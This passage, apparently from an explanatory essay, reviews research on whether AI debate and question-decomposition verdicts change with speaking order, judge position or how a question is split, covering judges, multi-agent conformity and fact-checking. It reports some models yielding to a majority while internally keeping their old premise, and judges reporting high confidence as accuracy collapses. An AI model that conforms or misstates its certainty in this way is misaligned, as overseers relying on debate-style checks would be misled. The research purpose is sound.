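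These percentages make the verdicts look more consistent than they are, because the more common answer always gets at least half of them. A judge tossing a coin would average about 61% over 12 verdicts, 58% over 24 and 64% over 8. Still, two debate verdicts picked at random from the same question and format would disagree at most about 27% of the time, even though the debaters, the sides they took and the order all varied.

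This could mean that debate leads to the same conclusion by many different paths, as a good stand-in for reflection should, or that the judge had in effect reached its verdict before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. However, they measured the prior beliefs of the four debaters but not those of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they can't say how often it kept its first opinion.

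Some of the questions may also have had a clearly better side. One was whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, and a judge could always answer no without being closed-minded. The selection of questions probably raised the agreement further, because the researchers started with 300 and discarded any on which at least one of the four debaters changed its answer after a rewording. The judge therefore saw mainly questions on which language models have settled views.

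Asking the judge for its opinion before each debate would help to separate these explanations. If its verdict matched that opinion even when the debaters gave it good reasons to change its mind, its consistency would come from ignoring their arguments. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) report a pattern of this kind in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, where judges tended to keep their initial stance regardless of which models were debating.

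Their study used about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, cultural norms and unsolved scientific problems. From datasets that recorded people's answers, they generally kept only questions where no answer had more than 70% support. Five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, answered the questions directly, compared two written answers, scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, or took part in a debate with a model as judge. The researchers allowed a neutral answer or a tie in each of these roles.

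The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly, but much more likely to take a side as judges or in a debate. A model asked whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends might reply that it depends on the person, but pick a winner when two debaters argue about it. Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges paid attention to the quality of the reasoning and presentation. This may explain part of the difference, since one answer can be better written even if neither is more correct.

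The judge's role is another choice that affects the verdict without changing the question. It also affects how to interpret flips. When a judge rates the two sides about equally, something as small as the order of two paragraphs can change its verdict, so a flip may just reflect a near tie if the judge can't declare one. The judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study and the judges in their 2026 study all had to choose a side, but every question in the 2026 study had a correct answer, so a flip there always included a wrong verdict.

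### What swapping and averaging repair

Researchers have long known that the order of arguments can influence a model judge, and they usually control for this by swapping them and averaging the results. Carro and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues as examples.

Averaging over both speaking orders cancels out a judge's preference for the first or second speaker. Suppose Alice and Bob argue equally well, but the judge sides with whoever comes first 80% of the time. If Alice always comes first, she appears to be much better than Bob. If each comes first half the time, both win 50% of their debates, which is the right result for comparing them.

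Balancing the order of the two sides doesn't restore the accuracy that the judge would have had without the bias, because an order effect hurts a usually accurate judge more when the true side comes second than it helps when the true side comes first. Suppose a judge would be right 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1, if order had no effect, and that coming first multiplies a side's odds by four while coming second divides them by four. The judge is then right 97% of the time with the true side first and 69% with it second. The average is 83%, so the bias lowers accuracy by 7 points even after perfect balancing.

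This order effect may be relevant to Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that debate can reduce accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. The small judges in the 2026 study also lost accuracy on average, and Carro and colleagues trace these losses mainly to debates where the true side went second. Separate results for each order would show whether other weak judges also lose accuracy mainly in those debates or simply can't follow the arguments.

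Averaging over both orders also leaves the flips in place. Gemma with correct beliefs was right 62% of the time on average, but on each question that flipped, it supported a different answer in each order. Someone who needs a verdict on such a question could toss a coin, which keeps average accuracy at 62%, or go by the order in which the judge was more confident. Gemma's reported confidence would be a poor guide, because it stayed above 93 out of 100 in every condition, even when accuracy collapsed.

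They could also accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. Gemma would then keep its verdicts on 24% to 35% of the questions and Qwen on 48% to 69%, and at least 85% of each model's remaining verdicts would be right. This would make the verdicts much more reliable but leave many questions unanswered.

The same rule fails when the judge starts from a false belief. Qwen would then keep 73% to 83% of its verdicts, and at most 6% of those would be right.

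Using a panel of judges doesn't remove the order effect if all the judges read the debate in the same order. Suppose each of three judges picks Bali 80% of the time when Bali's case comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. If they vote independently, the majority picks Bali 89.6% of the time in the first order and 35.2% in the second. Voting cancels out random differences between the judges but strengthens the preference they share, so the gap grows from 40 points to 54.4. Showing each order to half of a larger panel would avoid this, although the two halves might then disagree.

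In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven model judges. Panels that voted did not become significantly more accurate after reading the debates, and adding judges did not help significantly. When the judges also discussed the debate, the researchers listed their comments in one order in the first round and in reverse in the second, so each judge in a panel of three had an average position of two. Equal averages don't make the positions equivalent. If the first comment sets the direction of the discussion, the judge who makes it keeps that advantage even after going last in the next round.

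Flips also weaken the signal when developers use verdicts to train debaters, as Arnesen and colleagues did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). If the reward is the average of the verdicts in both orders, a flipped question gives each debater half a win. The honest debater earns no more than the dishonest one, so neither learns which arguments deserve to win. With a judge like Gemma, that would happen on at least 65% of the questions. If the developer instead uses one randomly chosen order, that order determines which debater gets the full reward on those questions.

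## Experiments that rerun a discussion with a different speaking order

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure without a judge, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own answers, and vote. Changing who speaks first can change everything the others say afterwards, so rerunning the discussion with a different first speaker tests the effect on the whole discussion, not only the effect of reading the answers in a different order.

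### Debate without a judge

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) distinguishes debate for oversight, which has a judge, from debate for answer generation, in which models try to improve their joint answer. In the second kind, no agent has to defend a side. Alice can argue for Alaska, read Bob's case for Bali and then vote for Bali, but a debater who did that in front of a judge would lose.

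These experiments can therefore show how an early answer affects agents who read it before giving their own, but not which of two committed debaters would win. Early answers can also influence judges who discuss a debate before voting, and in amplification one reply can influence the next subquestion.

### The strongest model first or last

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao formed groups of three agents, with two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the stronger model either first or last in each round. Each agent read everything said so far, and a majority vote on their final answers decided the group's answer. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks.

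They measured the strong agent's influence as the share of questions on which its answer prevailed, counting only questions where the two models gave different answers when asked alone and the group ended up with one of those two answers.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong agent first | Influence, strong agent last | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
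| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 combinations of benchmark and model pair, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke second. Accuracy was also higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and the same in two. The researchers don't report reruns of the same order, so some individual answers may have changed by chance, but chance would not explain why speaking first increased the strong agent's influence in every combination. Speaking order affected influence less when the strong model was much more capable than the weak one.

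Because the agents speak in rotation, the two orders are almost the same sequence. When the strong agent goes last, two weak agents speak before its first turn, and the order from then on is the same as when it goes first. The strong agent also gets the final turn, which in theory helps a debater facing a judge, but here it didn't make up for the two weak turns at the start.

### How 21 points of influence become 2.3 points of accuracy

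The influence figures cover only about 45% of the questions, or 450 out of 1,000. The strong agent's answer prevails on about 359 of these when the agent speaks first and 265 when it speaks last, a difference of about 95.

When the strong agent loses one of these questions, accuracy falls only if the strong agent was right. Accuracy rises if the weak agents were right and stays the same if both sides were wrong. For example, if the strong agent was right on 47 of the 95 questions, the weak agents on 24, and neither on the other 24, the group would lose 47 correct answers and gain 24. That is a net loss of 23 out of 1,000, which matches the reported 2.3 points.

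That loss is smaller than the gap in the models' accuracy would suggest. Alone, the strong models were right on 62.3% of questions and the weak ones on 41.3%. This 21-point difference comes entirely from questions on which they disagreed. If they disagreed on half the questions, the strong model was right 42 points more often on those, and replacing its answer with the weak model's on a typical 95 of them would reduce the number of correct answers by about 40. One possible explanation for the smaller loss is that the strong agent switched more readily when it was less certain of its own answer. Order could also have changed answers on questions outside the 450, so the figures can't confirm this explanation.

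Influence and accuracy did not change in a fixed proportion in this experiment. When Xu and colleagues told the strong agent, which was speaking last, to accommodate the others, its influence fell by 11 points and accuracy fell by 5.1. The drop in influence was about half as large as when the agent was moved from first to last, but the drop in accuracy was about twice as large.

The small change in accuracy also hides many changed answers. The two accuracies alone are consistent with anywhere from 2% to 65% of the group's answers switching between right and wrong. The influence figures imply that order changed the chosen answer on at least about 9% of questions, counting any switches from one wrong answer to another.

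### Two against one

The strong agent had to persuade at least one of the two identical weak agents, or they would outvote it. The strong agent still won most disagreements when it spoke last, so speaking first helped the weak agents but did not let them dominate.

The majority also makes it hard to say what caused the 21-point gap. A strong agent that speaks last reads two answers before giving its first, and they usually agree because the second weak agent is a copy of the first and has read its answer. The gap could therefore come from speaking late, being outnumbered, or both. The number of opponents can matter a great deal. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o agents answers from four peers. The agents were right 14% of the time when one peer had the correct answer, 61% when two did and 89% when three did.

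Putting the strong agent second would help separate the two causes. It would no longer speak first, but only one weak agent would have answered before it. If its influence stayed close to 80%, facing a majority would be the main problem. If its influence fell close to 59%, a single earlier answer would be enough to cause most of the loss. Groups with two strong agents and one weak one would be a further check.

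One discussion shows how the loss can happen. The question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Asked alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the group, two weak agents answered first and chose the thickness of the key. The strong agent immediately agreed, and all three kept that answer to the end.

When the researchers told the strong agent to challenge flaws and resist changing its answer without strong counterevidence, it chose the shaft diameter, and both weak agents switched in the next round. Across all the questions, this instruction raised the strong agent's influence from 58.8% to 68.4% and the group's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1%. Also telling the weak agents to be accommodating raised the strong agent's influence to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%. The weak agents evidently contributed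 something, since the groups also did better than the strong models alone.

### When later answers weigh more

Having every agent answer before reading the others' answers would keep the correct answer from disappearing in this way. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used that design and found that position still mattered, but in the opposite direction. In the main tests, ten agents answered independently, then each read the others' answers and revised its own. The researchers used the answer key to place correct answers either first or last among those the agents read.

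Placing them last generally produced the highest accuracy, and the gain was largest for some of the smaller models. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 41.2% with the usual arrangement to 64.0% for a small Qwen model, and from 87.2% to 90.4% for GPT-4o-mini. It stayed at 94.0% for the larger qwen-plus.

In another test on three questions, Zhang and colleagues inserted up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers in different orders. The result tended to favor whichever side came later, whether it was right or wrong. Twenty answers placed after 40 opposing ones changed about half the outcomes.

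The researchers tried placing the answer with the most support last, which doesn't require an answer key. The small Qwen model's score on the logic puzzles rose by 9 points to 50.0%, compared with a 23-point gain when they used the key.

The agents in this study wrote their first answers before reading any others, so it tests presentation order. The speaking-order study tests how early answers influence later ones as they are written. An early speaker could therefore persuade later agents, even if each agent gives most weight to the answer it read last. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show that both effects occur in the same group. Hao and colleagues found that peer order had little effect on GPT-4o agents answering graduate science questions, so the preference for later answers isn't universal.

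### Political debates in six orders

Speaking order can also have an effect at the start of a discussion that later appears to fade. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) gave three agents Republican, Democratic and neutral personas and tried all six speaking orders. The agents debated abortion, climate change, gun control and illegal immigration, with opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. A separate model rated the attitude in each statement from 1 to 7.

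Bandaru and colleagues found that speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes for every topic except immigration. It mainly affected the opening statements and first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had started. The paper gives no figures for the remaining difference, so it's unclear how completely the effect faded.

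The agents may have weighed the same arguments and reached a similar position by different routes, as one would want from a stand-in for reflection. They may also have conformed to the majority. The neutral agent was usually closer to the Democrat, so the Republican was outnumbered two to one whatever the speaking order, and giving in would have led to the same result each time. If the agents had conformed to whoever spoke first, the difference between speaking orders would have remained.

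A third possibility is that the model drifted back to its usual views. Republican agents moved towards Democratic positions across the experiments, including those that didn't vary speaking order. Announcing the closing statement also moved Republican agents further from their opening attitudes, on average by about twice the distance they had already covered. This extra movement almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the closing statement with an ordinary round. Similar closing attitudes could therefore come partly from telling the agents to conclude.

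The ratings may also reflect how the agents expressed themselves. Qian had models discuss 50 opinion questions and varied the tone of the instructions. Agents given friendly instructions reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for those given hostile ones. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, the agents ended with the answer they had started with.

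### Agreement without persuasion

Agents can converge without giving one another any reasons. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models whether code samples were correct. After the models read one another's verdicts and reasons once, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. These figures cover only the samples for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, which were easier than average.

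Shu then repeated the second round with different information:

| What the models saw before answering again | Share of the full rise in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the others | 80% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |
| Real verdicts without reasons | 92% |
| Real verdicts with reasons | 100% |

Most of the convergence happened when the models merely reconsidered their own verdicts. Seeing the other models' reasons raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points more than seeing their verdicts alone. Random verdicts also influenced the models, since 89.5% of the changes in that condition went towards the random majority.

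Hao and colleagues made a similar comparison with groups of five GPT-4o agents on questions where the agents disagreed. The agents changed 37% of their answers when asked again alone, 47% after seeing the other agents' answers, and 51% after seeing the other agents' reasons as well. If we only compared answers before and after discussion, we would attribute all of the changes to the discussion, even though agents also change many answers without it.

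Even when reasons change an agent's mind, they may be bad reasons. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and when it saw only the others' answers, but switched to one of those answers after reading the reasons. The switch was from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. Across all the questions, including those on which the agents had agreed from the start, the majority was right 77.35% of the time, whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

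*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents can also yield to a majority while their internal activity still carries the premise behind their old answer. When the researchers hid or removed an agent's earlier answer, the premise was still present in all four models tested. When that answer was visible, one of the four, Llama, retained almost none of the premise. This is evidence of conformity, although a trace of an old premise doesn't prove that the agent still relies on it.

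### A test for convergence on reasons

To find out why an order effect fades, researchers could stop two discussions after the first round, when the speaking order has already produced different attitudes. They could then continue each discussion in several ways and see when the gap closes. If only one cause were at work, the results would be:

| How the discussion continues | Return to the model's usual view | Conformity to the same majority | Convergence on good reasons |
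|---|---|---|---|
| Agents answer again alone | Closes | Remains | Remains |
| Agents see only the others' answers | Closes | Closes | Remains |
| Agents see answers with flawed reasons | Closes | Closes | Remains |
| Agents see answers with sound reasons | Closes | Closes | Closes |

Real groups would probably show a mixture of causes, and the gap remaining in each condition would indicate how much each cause contributed. The flawed reasons would need to be as long and as fluent as the sound ones. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on cases chosen because the model seemed easy to mislead on them. It adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when it saw only the answer, 78% when the answer came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87% when it came with a plausible but wrong explanation.

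A follow-up question could then test whether an agent had accepted a reason or only the group's conclusion. Suppose Alice drops her objection to Bali after Bob explains that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If she accepted the reason, she should also stop saying that lacking a passport rules out a trip to Japan next month. If she only went along with the group about Bali, she may still say there isn't enough time to get one.

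## Experiments on breaking a question into parts

The corresponding experiment for amplification changes the subquestions and keeps everything else the same, since there are no speakers to reorder. Researchers would write several valid decompositions of one question, have the same model work through each, and count how often the final answer changed. They would also run each decomposition several times to measure how much the answer varies between identical runs. No published study appears to have done all of this. Most existing studies compare a direct answer with the answer from a single decomposition.

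### What a direct test would involve

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The paper breaks this into finding the founding members, then their capitals, then the capital furthest north. Someone could instead list European capitals from north to south, then find the first one that belongs to a founding member. A model that knows all the facts will answer Germany either way.

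A third version might ask what the founding members' capitals were when they founded the union. West Germany's capital was then Bonn, so Amsterdam would be the northernmost capital and the answer would be the Netherlands. This version changes the question, though it looks reasonable, and an experimenter who included it would count a flip that the path didn't cause.

Someone therefore has to check the decompositions first, especially if a model wrote them. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) warns that models may skip necessary steps or add irrelevant ones. Madhwal and colleagues inspected 120 decompositions by an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, and judged 103 of them valid. At that rate, two decompositions of the same question would both be valid only about 74% of the time if errors were independent.

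Running each of four valid decompositions five times would produce 20 answers per question, which form 190 pairs. In 40 of those pairs, both answers come from the same decomposition, so the share that disagree measures rerun noise. The other 150 pairs compare different decompositions. If a larger share of these disagree, the choice of decomposition affects the answer.

### A direct answer compared with two steps

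Bottman, Liu and Richardson (*Operadic consistency*, 2026) tested whether a model's direct answer to a question matches the answer it reaches through subquestions. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures that describe how one operation's output can become another's input. Operadic consistency is the agreement condition from the theory of decomposition, and the study checks it on one decomposition per question.

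The researchers asked each model the original question, then the first subquestion, then the second subquestion with the first answer filled in. For example, they asked a model called Cogito v2.1 whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. It answered Clark Gable, her co-star. When they asked who the female star was, it correctly answered Vivien Leigh. When they then asked whom Leigh was married to, it named both of her husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the answer marked correct in the dataset. Breaking the question into parts kept the model from relying on a familiar but wrong association.

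Subquestions can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When asked directly which mythology includes the city where the sculptor Eutychides was born, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered Greek mythology. It also answered the first subquestion correctly, naming the city as Sicyon. The second subquestion was "What is Sicyon a part of?", and the model answered with the region, Corinthia, which was sensible because the subquestion no longer mentioned mythology. Even a decomposition from a published dataset can lose part of the original question.

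*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a similar loss when a method condenses several subquestions into one. The original question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, but the answer to the condensed question settled only half of it.

Bottman and colleagues tested twelve models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on four datasets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, StrategyQA and DROP). Each dataset supplied 403 to 625 questions that require combining two steps. Models whose own answers agreed more often were also more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 across the twelve models.

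Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because two correct answers to the same question must agree. A model that is right 90% of the time on both routes gives the same answer on both for at least 80% of questions, while a model that is right 30% of the time on both might never do so. Comparing answers from the same model is more informative. Suppose someone is given one right and one wrong answer from a model and has to guess which is which. A score based on three repeated samples already helps. Adding the agreement score raised the chance of guessing correctly by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

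The researchers also checked whether the routes disagreed only because the answers were unstable. They ran the second step ten times with more randomness and measured how much the answer varied. This variation predicted errors poorly, and agreement between the routes remained a strong predictor after they controlled for it, which suggests the disagreements are more than noise. The check didn't measure how much answers vary between reruns at the setting used for the main comparison. That setting minimized randomness but, as in Yorke's experiment, may not have removed it.

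For five models that write out long reasoning before answering, Bottman and colleagues took the subquestions from that reasoning. Adding the agreement score again improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones by 5 to 13 points. An early mistake in the reasoning can affect both answers, so agreement is weaker evidence here than it would be if the subquestions came from elsewhere.

The scoring rule also affects how often two routes appear to disagree when answers are free-form. Most DROP questions have numerical answers, and the researchers counted "five" and "5" as the same answer. When they used the dataset's stricter standard scoring, the correlation between agreement and accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

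### How often the two routes disagree

Madhwal and colleagues list the rates of agreement for nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. They checked every decomposition by hand. Each model answered directly, then with all the subquestions in a single prompt, then with one subquestion per prompt. The table shows how often the direct answer differed from each of the other two:

| Dataset | GPT-5.1, single prompt | GPT-5.1, separate prompts | Llama-3.3-70B, single prompt | Llama-3.3-70B, separate prompts |
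|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 6% | 8% | 41% | 34% |
| Bamboogle | 11% | 11% | 52% | 50% |
| CRAG | 18% | 17% | 48% | 44% |
| FRAMES | 21% | 30% | 74% | 76% |
| HotpotQA | 22% | 24% | 60% | 61% |
| MuSiQue | 35% | 40% | 74% | 72% |

Across all the questions, seeing the subquestions in a single prompt changed about 20% of GPT-5.1's answers, but its accuracy was 72% with or without them. Llama changed 59% of its answers, and its accuracy rose from about 40% to 50%.

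The subquestions may not have caused all of these changes. The prompt that listed them also contained worked examples, which the direct prompt did not. Madhwal and colleagues used a setting that minimized randomness where it was available, but GPT-5.1 didn't offer it. The table doesn't subtract the changes that would occur from rerunning the same prompt, for either model.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for the tallest building in the state where Yosemite National Park is located, and it correctly answered the Wilshire Grand Center. When given the subquestions, it correctly named California as the state but then gave the Salesforce Tower as the state's tallest building. A badly written decomposition can't explain this change, because the second subquestion was equivalent to the original question once the state was identified.

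Madhwal and colleagues report that when the two answers disagreed, both were wrong about 67% of the time for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure doesn't fit their other results. For GPT-5.1 on Mintaka, their percentage breakdown of disagreements requires at least 47 questions, but their agreement rates imply only about 19 disagreements. The numbers fit much better if the breakdown covers every question on which at least one answer was wrong, including those where both routes gave the same wrong answer.

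On that reading, when GPT-5.1's direct answer disagreed with the answer it reached through subquestions, both were wrong roughly half the time. The subquestions corrected a wrong direct answer in about a quarter of these cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in slightly more than a quarter. The direct answer was therefore wrong in nearly three quarters of the disagreements, compared with about one in six of the cases where the two answers agreed.

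### The same subquestions in separate contexts

In HCH, each copy of Hannah sees only the subquestion she receives. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this kind of separation with language models. A model from the Claude 1.3 family answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by writing and answering subquestions in one continuous text, or by answering each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question.

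They also tested the model on prompts with misleading cues, such as a user suggesting an answer:

| Method | Accuracy | Change with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | −3.6 points |

The loss was largest when the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one text, so writing subquestions did not by itself protect the model. Answering them in separate contexts greatly reduced the effect of the cues but lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A fresh context hides a misleading suggestion, but it can also hide a useful detail, such as the word "mythology" in the Eutychides example.

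Answering subquestions separately can also make newer models less accurate. In Madhwal and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time when it saw all the subquestions at once, but 68% when it answered them separately. Llama-3.3-70B did equally well both ways. The study didn't include misleading cues, so it doesn't show whether separation still protects newer models from them.

Madhwal and colleagues compared both methods with the direct answer but not with each other. If two methods differ from the direct answer on shares d₁ and d₂ of the questions, they differ from each other on at least |d₁ − d₂| and at most d₁ + d₂. The upper limit holds because the methods match each other wherever both match the direct answer. For GPT-5.1, the two methods used the same subquestions and differed from the direct answer on about 20% and 23% of questions, so they could disagree with each other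 on about 3% to 43%.

If two different decompositions each disagree with the direct answer on 20% of questions, they might disagree with each other on none of the questions or on as many as 40%. Comparing each with the direct answer therefore can't replace comparing them with each other.

### When splitting is worth the extra steps

Breaking a problem into parts makes each part easier but adds opportunities for error. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, using a method in which a model splits a problem, solves the parts and merges the solutions. The model can split the parts again, and one part can use another's result. Splitting is worthwhile only when the whole procedure, including the splitting and merging, succeeds at least as often as answering directly.

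Suppose a model splits a problem correctly 95% of the time, solves each of four parts correctly 97% of the time, and merges them correctly 95% of the time. If these steps fail independently and any failure ruins the answer, the procedure succeeds

0.95 × 0.97⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 80%

of the time. That is an improvement if the model would answer directly with 70% accuracy, but not if it would do so with 90%.

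The model could also reach the same four parts by splitting the problem in half, then splitting each half again. That takes three splits and three merges, so the success rate falls to

(0.95 × 0.95)³ × 0.97⁴ ≈ 65%.

If answering directly were 70% accurate, one decomposition would raise accuracy and the other would lower it, even though both end in the same parts. Because their accuracies differ by 15 points, their final answers would differ on at least 15% of the questions.

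Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on 100 problems at each of several sizes. In one task, the model had to take a particular letter from every word in a list and join the letters. When the prompts included examples of this task, splitting the problem overtook the best competing method at a list length somewhere between 20 and 50 words. When the examples came from other tasks, it overtook that method between 10 and 20 words. In a harder task, which required replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, splitting overtook the best competing method between five and seven words.

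Mistakes in the parts often carried over into the final answer, though the prompt allowed the model to correct them while merging. The researchers note that the maximum number of parts per split may affect accuracy, but they treat it as fixed in their analysis. Lists of words would suit a direct test of path dependence because each list has a known answer and can be split in many equally valid ways. An experimenter could cut the same list into two, four or ten parts and count how often the answer changes.

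### Different ways to split a claim

Research on automated fact-checking comes closest to varying how a question is broken into parts. A common measure, FActScore, breaks a text into small claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) finds that this score depends on the method used to break up the text.

The score can change even if the checker never makes a mistake. Take the sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist, won two Nobel Prizes in physics." Her second prize was in chemistry. Here are two ways to split the sentence:

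| Coarse split | Fine split |
|---|---|
| She was a Polish-born physicist (true) | She was born in Poland (true) |
| She won two Nobel Prizes in physics (false) | She was a physicist (true) |
| | She won two Nobel Prizes (true) |
| | Both prizes were in physics (false) |
| Score: 50% | Score: 75% |

The fine split looks more favorable only because it divides the true material into more pieces. Someone could raise the score further by dividing it again, much as they could lower the heart patient's estimated risk of death by dividing survival into more outcomes.

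A method that turns verdicts on the parts into one verdict also needs a suitable rule for combining them. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a compound claim and takes the most common verdict on its parts. It describes a biomedical claim with three parts, one of which misstates the direction in which certain neurons degenerate. Strong evidence for the other two parts obscured the error, and checking the faulty part separately exposed it. But if the model marks the other two parts as supported, a majority vote still accepts the whole claim by two to one. The claim is true only if all three parts are, so one contradicted part should be enough to reject it.

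Splitting claims into parts doesn't reliably improve fact-checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that results depend on how a method splits claims, and that the benefits vary with input length and the checking model's strength. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence and finds no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

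The survey adds that splitting a claim can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. "The mayor cut the police budget and crime rose" suggests that the cut caused the rise. A checker who splits it into two statements may find both true and never examine whether the cut caused the rise.

These studies show that how a question is split affects scores and accuracy. Because the results are averages, they don't show how often the verdict on an individual claim changes with the split, and some of the difference may arise because some splits are better than others. The ideal experiment would compare only valid splits and combine the answers to the parts with a rule that suits each split.

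### Splitting problems among people

The nonprofit Ought tested factored cognition, the idea behind amplification, with human participants from about 2018 to 2020. In one format, programmers took turns working on a problem for a few minutes each and left notes for the next person. In another, participants judged an argument about a film review one step at a time, without reading the whole review.

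Ought tested whether people could solve problems at all when each of them saw so little. It did not test whether different teams would reach the same answer after breaking a question up differently, and it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

Researchers could test for path dependence by giving the same question to many teams, half using one decomposition and half using another. Teams with the same decomposition would sometimes disagree because their members differ, and this disagreement would be the baseline for comparing teams with different decompositions. The experiment would be expensive, since each question needs several teams, but it would test the human judgment that amplification is meant to extend.

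### Agreement as a warning system

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still use disagreement between decompositions as a warning. A model could decline to answer whenever its answers conflict, or pass the question to a person. Madhwal and colleagues tested the first option by having models withhold the direct answer if it differed from the answer they reached using subquestions.

GPT-5.1 answered 54% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when asked directly. Under this rule, it would withhold 35% of its answers, about three quarters of which would be wrong. About 70% of the remaining answers would be right. Choosing the other answer when the two conflict would help much less, because that answer is often wrong too.

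Asking a model the same question several times can also help identify wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues compared variation among repeated direct answers with disagreement between direct and decomposed answers. They used three datasets and a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right and wrong answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, disagreement with the decomposed answer scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for variation among seven direct answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, variation among the repeated answers did slightly better, at 0.76 compared with 0.73. For a strong model, rerunning the question may therefore be as useful for detecting errors as changing the path.

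Neither check catches an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model consistently misidentifies Denmark as a founding member of the European Union. It will choose Copenhagen and answer Denmark whether it starts from the founding members or from a list of capitals. The two decompositions agree because both rely on the same error.

Such errors are common. When all the subquestions were in one prompt, disagreement between answers revealed 59% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue, 40% on CRAG and 32% on Mintaka. The other errors went undetected because the answers were consistent.

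Requiring more decompositions to agree doesn't necessarily help with shared errors. Suppose each decomposition leads to the right answer 80% of the time. On 10% of questions, a false belief produces the same wrong answer every time, and all other errors are independent and never match. Two decompositions then agree on 81% of questions, and 88% of those answers are right. Requiring a third to agree removes some correct answers but none of the shared errors, so only 73% of questions remain, and 86% of those answers are right.

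Asking a model whether it is sure of its answer can catch some errors that remain when its direct and decomposed answers agree. On CRAG, Madhwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 whether it was sure of its direct answer, and withheld that answer if the model expressed doubt or if the answer conflicted with the decomposed one. This combined test scored 0.75 at detecting errors, compared with 0.66 for the certainty question alone and 0.53 for disagreement alone, on a scale that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

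Disagreement between routes would become a less useful warning if developers trained models to agree with themselves, since a model can do that by repeating the same mistake on every route. Bottman and colleagues recommend using operadic consistency alongside other signals and not as a training target on its own.

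## Arguments about whether a path-dependent verdict can stand in for reflection

Whether a procedure is disqualified because its verdict changes with the path taken depends partly on the question. If two ways of decomposing the question of which capital is northernmost lead to different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and we can say so without resolving any philosophical dispute. But if two debates lead someone to opposite views about what they owe to strangers, careful reflection might also have led them to either view.

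Many practical questions mix facts with values, so a verdict about values can flip because of a factual mistake. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without feelings. If Alfred learns this on one path but not on another, the verdicts about the puppy differ because one rests on a false belief. Cases are harder when both paths leave the person with the same correct facts.

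### One question about values, two opposite verdicts

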